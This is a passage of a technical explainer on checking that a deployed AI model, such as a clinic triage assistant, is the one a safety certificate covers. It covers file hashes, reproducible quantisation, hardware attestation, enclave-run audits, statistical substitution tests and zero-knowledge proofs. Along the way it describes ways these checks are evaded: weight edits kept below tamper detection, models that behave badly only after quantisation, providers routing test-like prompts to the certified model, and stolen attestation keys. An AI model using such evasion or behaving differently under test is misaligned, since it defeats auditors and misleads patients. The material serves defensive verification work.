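| Weights, part 2 | 4c07 | **d2e8** | Absent | 17bb |
| Weights, part 3 | a86e | a86e | Absent | c043 |
| Quantised weights | None | None | 70fd | None |
| Tokenizer | 03b5 | 03b5 | 03b5 | 03b5 |
| Chat template | e19c | e19c | e19c | e19c |
| Whole list | 61d4 | b72a | 2f08 | 8ac6 |

When one file has been replaced, the technician can see which one. If she had only the hash of the whole list, she would know that something was wrong but not which file was affected. She can't tell from the hash whether the cause was a failed download or an attack. She should fetch the file again from the publisher and repeat the check before anyone uses the assistant.

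Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The program divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block and replaces each weight with a small whole number. With a scale of 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.3174 is stored as 6, which becomes 0.30 when multiplied by the scale. At about four bits per weight, the 16 gigabytes shrink to roughly 5. The quantised model may give almost the same answers, but its hash is as different from the original's as an unrelated model's would be.

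Fine-tuning is further training, perhaps on the clinic's own triage records. It usually changes the weights, as in the table. But some methods leave the original files alone and put the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. All the original hashes then still match, so the technician will notice the change only if she looks for extra files.

Accepting a model whose weights are merely close to the certified ones is risky, because small edits can change its answers. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) edited the numbers for a single word in a quantised model, keeping each edit too small for their tampering test to detect. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method failed on one of the three prompts they tried, but a similar edit that changed "urgent" to "routine" would be unacceptable in a clinic.

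A quantised or fine-tuned model therefore needs a new certificate, or at least evidence of exactly how somebody changed the certified one.

### Proving how a model was converted

Quantisation is a calculation, so an independent party can repeat it on the original files and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face and found that none published enough information for this. Of these, 148 lacked only a record of the software version and the environment in which the publisher had built the quantising program.

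Such details matter because of rounding. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round once at the end or once after each operation. The two results occasionally differ in the last digit, which can lead the program to choose a different scale for a block and store different numbers. One compiler setting removed most of these differences on the machines Liu and Tsai tested, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, the setting was not the default in llama.cpp, the widely used program they studied.

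They then tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four of Alibaba's Qwen models. They could reproduce one using only the information in the model descriptions. After they supplied the precision used for each part of the model and the right compiler setting, they matched seven of the eight exactly on a standard PC processor.

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one input exactly. Some publishers first run the model on sample text to measure which weights need the most precision. When Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same text, none of the 186 sets of measurements came out identical. A publisher therefore has to supply its own measurements and include their hash in the record.

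Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a list of everything that went into the conversion. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log, where the clinic could look them up. Secure hardware could also attest the conversion without anyone repeating it. A signature on the quantised file alone is weaker evidence, because a dishonest converter can alter the file and then sign it.

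Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was faithful. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but badly after quantisation, and a faithful conversion of such a model produces the bad behaviour. For an assistant that handles chest pain, the issuer should test the quantised version that the clinic will run and put its hash in the certificate. Proof of a faithful conversion might justify shortening that test, but not skipping it.

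Fine-tuning is harder to repeat, since the training data may be private patient records and repeated training runs often do not produce identical weights. The vendor can still sign a record of the starting model, the data and the settings. But people fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, so the issuer has to test the result again.

### What a bill of materials adds

An AI bill of materials describes the files that a manifest only identifies. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six areas for it to cover: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI, though *AIBoMGen* (2026) notes that few organisations use them.

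For someone checking a certificate, the most useful entry in the bill of materials is the model's ancestry. If the hash of the clinic's model matches nothing on the certificate, this entry may show that the file is a quantised copy of a certified model, so the technician knows which conversion record to ask for.

Software can also act on the other entries. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) describes a computing cluster that blocked a validly signed model because its bill of materials listed an unacceptable licence. The clinic could set a similar rule to block any model without a named base model.

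Such rules depend on complete entries. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. About 73% listed a licence and 39% listed any datasets, but only 211 models had a description with real content. Part of the shortfall may come from the tool, since two fields were empty for every model.

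A bill of materials needs a signature too, and it should contain the hashes of the files it describes. Otherwise someone could attach an accurate description to the wrong model. The signature doesn't prove that the entries are true, because the publisher usually writes them.

### Stolen keys and unsigned parts

Even a large AI company can have trouble protecting its signing keys. On 31 March 2026, the process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a common programming library (OpenAI, 2026). The process had access to the company's signing certificate and notarisation material. In May, a second attack, through software called TanStack, reached its signing credentials. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company found no sign of their misuse, but it replaced its certificates and planned to revoke the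 old one on 12 June. After that date, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificate.

Apple could enforce the revocation because macOS checks apps when they start. A clinic that verified its model only at installation would not have this protection. If the publisher lost its key the following month, the clinic would find out only by repeating the check or reading the news.

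Attackers can exploit a model's supporting files even when every weight is genuine. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when the publisher signs the weights but not the templates and other supporting files. Signing every file and checking the signatures whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on public model sites, where people expect to edit templates freely.

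A publisher's manifest also cannot include what the clinic adds later, such as its system prompt, tools and filters. The technician has to check those against the issuer's longer list of assessed parts. The documents that the assistant looks up may change every week, so the issuer can either sign a new list each time or leave them out and say so in the scope line. If it leaves them out, an outdated page of triage advice could mislead a patient even though every hash still matches.

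## Using secure hardware to check a remote service

If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the clinic's technician has no files to hash. She could ask the vendor for the hash, but a vendor that had switched models could send her the old model's hash. The evidence has to come from something in the data centre that the vendor cannot control, and the best candidate so far is the processor.

Some server processors can set up a secure enclave, usually called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a protected area that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists designs from Intel, AMD and Arm as the prominent ones. Newer enclaves can hold a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement of what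 software it loaded.

### From start-up to the encrypted connection

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes a working system in detail. It lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages without Meta being able to read them. The clinic's vendor could follow the same steps:

1. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. Each layer of software then checks the next one before running it. The first hash is the measurement.
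2. **Challenge.** The user's phone sends a fresh random number.
3. **New key.** Software inside the enclave generates a key pair for this connection. The private key stays in the enclave.
4. **Signed report.** The security processor signs the measurement together with the hash of the new public key and the hash of a bundle of evidence, which includes the random number:

   report = Sign(chip's key, measurement + H(public key) + H(evidence))

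5. **Check.** The phone verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at AMD's root key, a copy of which comes with the app. It confirms that the random number and the public key are the right ones, and that a public log lists the measured software.
6. **Message.** Only then does the phone send the user's text, over a connection that depends on the enclave's private key.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found that an early version lacked this protection, a flaw Meta later fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept its report and keys and posed as Meta's server from then on.

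Without the public key in the report, a dishonest vendor could run the measured software in one enclave, forward that enclave's reports to patients, and answer their messages from another machine. The key lets the patient's phone set up an encrypted connection to the measured software itself.

The model's weights need an extra step because they are far larger than the software and load later. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design that puts the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and settings inside the measured software. At start-up, a loader hashes the downloaded files and runs the model only if every hash matches, so the measurement covers the model indirectly. The same software checks the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, so the user does not have to.

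If the issuer included this measurement in the safety certificate, the patient's phone could compare the running system with the certified one. This comparison is the hardest step in validating a certificate for a remote service.

### What a measurement can miss

An attestation report shows that a certain program started on a genuine chip. The program may still have bugs, and the model may still give dangerous advice.

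The basic report also doesn't show which answer the program gave. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes attestation from "proof of execution", in which the hardware also provides evidence that a given function ran on a given input and produced a given output. A patient would need proof of execution to prove that the certified assistant had told her that her chest pain was indigestion.

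A more practical problem is that the machine may load something that nobody measured. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's system, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the enclave read a configuration file after the measurement, so a malicious insider could have used the file to load other code without changing the measurement. In another, the host computer supplied an unmeasured description of the machine's hardware, which an attacker could have falsified to gain access to the enclave's memory. The system also relied on the firmware to report how recent its own security patches were, and it failed to verify NVIDIA's attestation of the GPUs.

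Before launch, Meta resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four. It did not fix eight minor ones and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to the implementation rather than the basic idea, but thinks other companies are likely to repeat them. An issuer that relies on attestation should therefore check what the measurement includes as carefully as it checks the model. If the clinic's system prompt is in an unmeasured file, the clinic can rewrite the prompt and attestation will still pass.

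Tools are harder to cover because they often run outside the enclave. When WhatsApp's assistant needs current information, for example, it sends a search query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. The clinic's appointment book would probably be outside too. Attestation could show that the certified program had searched for a free appointment, but not that the appointment book had returned the correct result.

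### Running the audit in an enclave

In the approach described so far, the hardware identifies the software, but the user has to trust the issuer's account of the tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the tests in an enclave as well, so that the hardware signs the result.

Their design also solves a problem of mutual distrust. A developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and an auditor may not want to show the developer its questions, since the developer could train the model on them. Each encrypts its material so that only the enclave can open it. The design has three protocols:

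| Protocol | What goes into the enclave | What the attestation ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | The full model, from the developer | The hashes of the full model and its quantised copy |
| Audit | The model, from the developer; the test program and questions, from the auditor | The hash of the model, the hash of the test material and the result |
| Inference | The model, from the developer; a prompt, from the user | The hash of the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result |

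Each attestation also includes the measurement of the enclave's own software.

In the prepare protocol, the enclave quantises the model, returns the encrypted copy to the developer and publishes the attestation in a public log. In the audit protocol, it runs the test program in a sandbox, a closed-off area where malicious code cannot tamper with the measurements. The enclave outputs only one combined result, which goes into the log with its attestation.

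In the inference protocol, a new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the model. It shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the attestations. The patient sends her question, encrypted to this enclave, and receives an answer with an attestation linking the answer to the audited model. If the answer is dangerous, she can show this attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

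This would improve on an ordinary certificate because an issuer could no longer confuse two results or report a test it never ran, and a vendor could not deploy the wrong version by accident. But the hardware cannot verify that the test was any good. A lenient auditor could upload ten easy questions, and outsiders would see only their hash. In this design, the auditor shares the questions with a regulator so that someone else can judge them. Without that review, the patient would depend on the issuer's reputation as much as before.

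There is another gap if the clinic adds a system prompt to each patient's message. The system prompt becomes part of the prompt in the attestation, but the auditor may never have tested the model with it. To close this gap, the auditor would have to include the clinic's system prompt in the test material, and the enclave would have to reject any other system prompt.

### The prototype and its costs

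Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. It ran a 4-bit quantised version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. They tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summarisation) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke offensive replies). They repeated the tests on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a GPU with the 16-bit model.

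| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | Ordinary CPU, same hourly price | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

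A token is a piece of text, about four characters of English. By these figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 that *Attestable Audits* gives for the prototype is actually the ratio of the ordinary CPU's cost to the GPU's ($2.61 to $0.12). Using the enclave slightly more than doubles the CPU cost. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves could not use.

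The extra time and money matter much less for the audit than for the service. At these rates, an audit with 500 questions and 200-token answers would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, which any issuer could afford. But a patient would wait nearly two minutes for one 200-token answer, compared with about a second on the GPU.

### Can a quantised model stand in for the full one?

An enclave may be too small for the full model, so the prepare protocol lets the developer have a quantised copy audited and still offer users the full model. According to Schnabl and colleagues, the developer can convince others that this audit is "a valid approximation". But faithfully converting the model doesn't guarantee that the copy behaves like the original, and the prototype's results are mixed.

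On MMLU, the copy in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model, and its summaries were less similar to the reference summaries. Quantisation may not explain the whole difference, because the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. Many of the copy's errors on MMLU were replies that the scoring program couldn't read as A, B, C or D. Excluding those replies raises its score to 57.4%.

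The rates of toxic replies were close, at 12 and 13 out of 500, but the test might not detect even a twofold difference between the models, because 12 in 500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1.2% and 4.2%. An appendix also reports small differences in toxicity between copies at 2, 4 and 8 bits, but it doesn't include the 16-bit model, so it can't show whether one model is more toxic than the other.

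Even similar averages would not be enough for the clinic, because two versions of an assistant could each miss 2% of heart attacks but in different patients. The full model might also have a harmful behaviour that quantising removes, and an audit of the quantised copy would never find it. A certificate based on this protocol should therefore read "a 4-bit copy of this model scored 97%", not "this model scored 97%".

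The inference protocol allows the vendor to avoid the problem by serving the same version that the auditor tested. A GPU enclave could also hold this model at full precision, so the auditor would not need a copy. Models too large for one GPU might still need the prepare step.

### Enclaves with GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues estimated that a finished version on GPUs might cost as little as five times as much as ordinary serving. Other measurements suggest this was too pessimistic. Engineers at Phala, which sells computing in enclaves, tested NVIDIA's H100 in 2024 and found that the chip's protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, and queries to large models hardly at all. Phala has a commercial interest in reporting a low number, but the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, which does matter less when the GPU has more arithmetic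 to do.

The attestation adds very little to this. In both Meta's system and the design in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, software in the enclave checks the GPU's signed report before the model starts serving, rather than before every answer. The patient's phone only has to verify a few signatures when it connects.

Some GPUs still don't fully protect the data they process. According to Meta, NVIDIA's H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the fast links that join several GPUs when a model is too large for one. Meta relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast links, and says that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt them.

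Another approach leaves the model on ordinary hardware and uses a small enclave for spot checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes such a system, called AFTUNE. A language model consists of many layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. AFTUNE groups these layers into blocks. For every answer, the provider records the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the client. The client later picks a block, and an enclave reloads that block's weights, repeats its calculation and compares the results with the provider's records. The provider cannot tailor its records to the check because it must send the hashes before it knows which block the client will pick.

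If the provider replaced the whole model, a check of any block should reveal it. A subtler provider might alter one block out of ten. A random check of one answer would then find the change only 10% of the time, but checks of 22 answers would find it with a probability of

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

Rounding is the weak point, as it was in reproducing quantised files. Processors round differently, so the enclave has to allow small discrepancies between their results. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the discrepancies were large enough for an attacker to hide changes among them. A 32-bit format made the discrepancies 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but it doubles the memory the model needs.

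AFTUNE also works for fine-tuning, where it increased the running time for two language models by 11% to 36%. Checking one block of the training took 21 to 122 seconds. A patient with chest pain cannot wait for a spot check, but the clinic could check a sample of the previous day's conversations.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Hundreds of millions of people already have devices or apps that can use remote attestation. All three large systems are designed to protect privacy, and none attaches a safety result to the model.

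| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | Suggestions and transcript summaries on Pixel phones | Message summaries and writing help in WhatsApp |
| Who checks the server | The user's Apple device | The user's device checks the first server; Google's servers check the rest | The WhatsApp app |
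| What outsiders can inspect | Operating system, applications and other executables | Hashes of the server programs; a summary of an outside audit | Programs, for eligible researchers; users can export a record of their own requests |
| Safety result for the model | None | None | None |

Apple gives outsiders the most material for checking its system. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a device encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Apple committed to publishing every production release within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can also run a release on their own Macs to look for faults, using tools described in MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

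On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that some of this work would move to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). The servers there use Intel processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs instead of Apple's chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised the same public inspection for these servers, but it planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview and publish the detailed guide later.

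Google's system requires users to trust the company more. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the user's device checks a front-end server, which connects to other servers that Google has checked internally against its own reference values. Google publishes hashes of the server programs, but in November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. *Private AI Compute* gives the example of the Pixel Recorder app, which uses the system to summarise transcripts in more languages.

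Google also hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says that the review covered "selected aspects". Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on it (NCC Group, 2025, full report). They found that, under certain conditions, differences in timing could reveal who had sent a request, but Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once (The Hacker News, 2025). A user learns from this that specialists looked for privacy faults but were not asked whether the model gives good advice.

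Meta's system gives individual users the most convenient evidence. Anyone can turn on a setting in WhatsApp that records their requests, then export the answers together with the attestation reports and the log's signatures. A patient with a similar record from the clinic's assistant could give it to a lawyer or a regulator.

The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log for Meta. It is a simple list without a Merkle tree, so it offers less protection than the web's certificate logs if Cloudflare is dishonest. Meta logs the hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps the contents private, so an outsider can detect that the model has changed but can't test the new one independently. Meta also limits how long old versions remain valid, to weeks for the basic software and months for models. It publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and each list's signature expires after a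 day, much like the short status statements an issuer of safety certificates could use.

In all three systems, the software that checks the company's servers comes from the same company. A dishonest company could release an update that skips the check without the user noticing, although researchers who examine the app might find out. The problem is worse for a patient using a web browser. When Apple introduced its system in 2024, it noted that browsers had no widely deployed way to confirm what software a cloud service was running. The clinic could add a check to its web page, but the code for that check would come from the same server it is meant to check. The patient would need a checking tool from somebody else, such as the browser's maker or the issuer.

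The clinic's vendor may also be unable to buy an attested model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey from September, found that Google's and Amazon's main services for renting AI models did not offer customers attestation of the model's answers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. It rates the technology as "near-term" because the hardware is ready and providers could adapt their services within two or three years if a regulator required it. *From Models to Services* (2026), however, still lists confirming the identity of a closed model at production scale as an open problem. A vendor that doesn't want to wait can rent an enclave with a GPU and run an openly available model in it.

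### Attacks by someone who can reach the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, all requiring physical access to the server. One, Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, used equipment costing about $50. It could read and change protected data on SGX, Intel's older type of enclave, and defeat attestation on AMD's enclaves. Another, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses for SGX attestation.

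Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published later in October, extracted attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory, including fully updated ones. It also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, so that a model could run without protection while the attestation evidence still looked valid. The equipment for the attack cost less than $1,000.

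Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. The reply is consistent with both companies' published security goals, which already excluded such attacks. Protection against them therefore depends on the cloud provider's physical security, such as locks and guards.

This matters more for safety certificates than for most uses of enclaves. A bank that rents an enclave mainly wants protection from other people's software, and it may trust the data centre's staff. A patient, however, wants to know whether the vendor is serving the certified model, and a vendor with its own servers has enough physical access to extract a key from one of them. It could then use that key to sign a false report for any model on any machine, much as the DigiNotar intruder could sign a certificate for any website.

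A vendor that rents servers from a large cloud provider can't easily get at the hardware, so its attestations deserve more confidence. But it could still buy a similar server, extract that machine's key and send patients reports signed with it. To prevent this, the patient's phone must accept only reports from chips known to be in a guarded data centre. Meta now records its authorised machines in the outside log, after Trail of Bits found that Meta needed tighter control over which processors to trust. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in its system. An issuer that accepts attestation should ask for a similar list and find out who has physical access to the machines.

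### Depending on the chip maker

Even if the hardware's protections were perfect, the chain of signatures would still end at a key that belongs to the chip maker. AMD, or anyone who stole its root key, could certify chips that do not exist, and WhatsApp would accept those chips' reports. Meta's white paper treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as out of scope. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues depends even more on a single company, because Amazon both designs the enclaves and runs the data centre.

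Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the protocols on hardware from several makers, so that each user can choose which attestation to trust. But the model and the auditor's questions would then go into every enclave, and a flaw in any one enclave could leak both.

On Google's servers, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers for any component that could leak user data. An attacker who had compromised only Intel, NVIDIA or Google would therefore fail (InfoQ, 2026). Few vendors could negotiate such an arrangement for serving patients. For the audit alone, however, an issuer could require matching results from two makers' enclaves, and the second run would cost little at the prototype's prices.

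## Checking a remote service without secure hardware

Few AI services offer attestation. Without it, the clinic's technician can still study the assistant's replies for signs that a different model wrote them, which requires no help from the vendor. The vendor could also send a mathematical proof with each reply, but this takes a lot of computing.

### Why a provider would switch models

Model substitution usually saves the provider money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sells access to the 405-billion-parameter Llama model but answers with the 70-billion version or a quantised copy. A provider may also reroute requests to another model when one model's servers are overloaded, without meaning to deceive anyone.

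*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save computation that are harder to notice. The provider can skip some of the model's layers, drop the earlier turns of a long conversation, cut the hidden reasoning before an answer, or reuse a stored answer to a similar question. Reusing answers would be dangerous in triage, where two similar patients may differ in the one symptom that matters.

A developer may also update its model without notice and keep the old name. The clinic then gets a model that nobody has assessed, and its vendor may not know.

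### Comparing two sets of replies

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two different replies to one question don't prove that they came from different models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many replies instead. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the advertised model, then tests the hypothesis that both produce each possible reply with the same probability.

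For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token. She averages these counts and computes

distance = (agreement within the reference) + (agreement within the service) − 2 × (agreement between the two)

Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service agree at 14, and a reference reply and a service reply agree at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. For identical models it would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be chance, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recompute the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 1% of the splits give a distance of 6 or more, she rejects the hypothesis that the models are identical.

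In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It detected every swap to a different model except those within the Llama family, which it caught about 75% of the time. This weakness matters because a provider trying to save money would choose a cheaper model from the same family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model from a single provider, in the summer of 2024. The sample covered nine providers and four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. The most expensive single test cost $0.93. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together.ai's passed them all. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai.

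A provider can fail the test without intending to deceive anyone, for example by using different software or setting something up wrongly. But some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different company's model would have been, and only two of the providers disclosed optimisations that could change the replies. The motive matters less to someone relying on a certificate, because the issuer assessed a different version from the one the provider is running.

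### How a provider can beat the test

Cai and colleagues tried the same test on providers that cheat more carefully. When a quantised model supplied only 20% of the replies, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. With smaller models, it caught quantisation less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the quantised copy. That rate is far below the median Gao and colleagues reported, so the test's power seems to depend a lot on the model and the kind of change.

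Other methods did no better at detecting quantisation. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because a system prompt that begins "You are LLaMA" often changes the answer.

A little arithmetic shows why occasional substitution is so hard to prove. If 5% of requests go to a substitute, the chance of meeting it at least once in 59 requests is

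1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

The tester also has to recognise a substituted reply when she gets one. Suppose her classifier is right about 80% of single replies, roughly the accuracy earlier research achieved in telling larger from smaller models of one series. It mistakenly flags 20% of an honest provider's replies. If the provider substitutes 5% of replies, the classifier flags 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%. In 59 replies, that is about 14 flags instead of 12, a difference too small to support an accusation. She would need about 2,000 replies for a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider.

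A provider can evade the test by comparing incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, sending the matches to the certified model and sending all other prompts to the cheap one. This is different from a model changing its own behaviour under test, which needs no help from the provider. The statistical test is especially easy to spot because the tester sends each prompt about ten times. She can make it harder to spot by writing new questions that resemble patients' messages and spreading them over several ordinary accounts and several weeks. The test then costs more, and the provider may still recognise her payment details.

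### Resellers and fingerprints

The risk grows when a company buys access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. It ran the test by Gao and colleagues on eight configurations from three resellers and also used LLMmap, which identifies a model by its characteristic replies. The audit found undisclosed substitution, weaker capabilities and different safety behaviour. A close enough imitation could pass both tests, so the paper takes a pass to mean only that there was no evidence of substitution. Resellers also change their sources without notice, so an earlier pass may no longer apply.

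A newer method also estimates how often a reseller substitutes another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluated it on 16 models from 10 families, using swaps within and between families and mixtures of genuine and substitute replies. Such an estimate would be more useful to the clinic than a simple alarm, because a rare reroute under heavy load and a wholesale swap call for different conversations with the vendor. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses the related problem of a provider that serves the right model but lets it reason less than the customer paid for.

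Detecting a change in a model takes less testing than identifying the model. Some services return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that a one-token prompt and the log probabilities from a one-token reply can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that also uses only the first token of each reply. Both methods compare a service's replies with its earlier ones, so the tester doesn't need a copy of the model. However, they can't show what changed, and they miss any substitution that began before the first measurement. The issuer should therefore take that measurement during the assessment.

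### Who could run the tests

A patient has only one conversation and no reference to compare it with, so someone else has to test the assistant for her. The clinic could afford to do this at these prices. A consumer organisation or an insurer could test many assistants and publish the results. The certificate's issuer is best placed to run the tests because it has already had access to the system it assessed.

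Whoever does it, the certificate has to contain more than a model's name:

- the exact version, its number format, the system prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are
- a reference, which can be a copy of the system that the issuer keeps running or a stored set of replies
- the name of the test, its rate of false alarms and the result that counts as a failure
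- the date of the first measurement

If the issuer published the stored replies, the vendor would also learn which prompts to watch for, so the issuer should keep most of them secret. A running copy avoids this problem, but if the vendor rents its model, the copy works only while the developer keeps the old version available.

The assistant's replies can also change for innocent reasons, such as the clinic updating its opening hours. The reference copy therefore needs the same documents as the assistant, or the test has to avoid questions that depend on them.

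An issuer that tests 40 assistants every week with a 1% false-alarm rate can expect about 21 false alarms a year. It should therefore repeat a failed test before suspending a certificate.

### Running the same request again

An issuer with the weights can't reliably check the assistant by repeating some of its conversations and comparing the replies word for word, because rounding can change the replies even when the model is the same. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services with randomness switched off, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

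*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a GPU's rounding decisions follow predictable rules that software can reproduce, so a verifier can repeat the provider's calculation exactly. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) instead have the provider record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which reveals unauthorised changes to the model.

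As Song points out, methods like these help only a verifier who has the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random seed. An issuer could get all three under a confidentiality agreement if patients consent, but the patient could not.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can convince the patient's phone that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data in it. In this case the private data are the model's weights, w. The public parts are her message, x, and the reply, y. The provider proves that it knows a w for which

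C(x, w) = y

where C is the model's calculation written as a long series of additions and multiplications. For steps that do not fit this form, the provider proves that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe both techniques.

The equation alone would not be enough, because the provider could use any weights that give the right reply. The provider therefore has to publish a commitment beforehand, which is a short value, much like a hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each proof then shows that the committed weights produced the reply. If the issuer puts the commitment in the safety certificate, the phone can check that the reply came from the certified weights.

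The provider encodes every step of the calculation as a polynomial, and the phone checks it at a few random points instead of repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, the chance that one random check misses a false polynomial is below 1 in 10³².

A provider can prove test results in the same way. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combines proofs of a model's outputs on a whole dataset into a certified result, for example that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. A zkSNARK is a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof. If the commitment in this result matches the one in a later reply, the patient knows that the reply came from the tested weights. The test questions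 are public in this scheme, whereas *Attestable Audits*, the enclave design, keeps them hidden from the developer.

Scaramuzza and colleagues motivate such proofs with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted far less during tests than on the road. The comparison fits a vendor that swaps models after the audit, but Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in both situations, and that software detected when it was being tested. A proof that the software had not changed would have been correct but would not have exposed the fraud.

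### How long the proofs take

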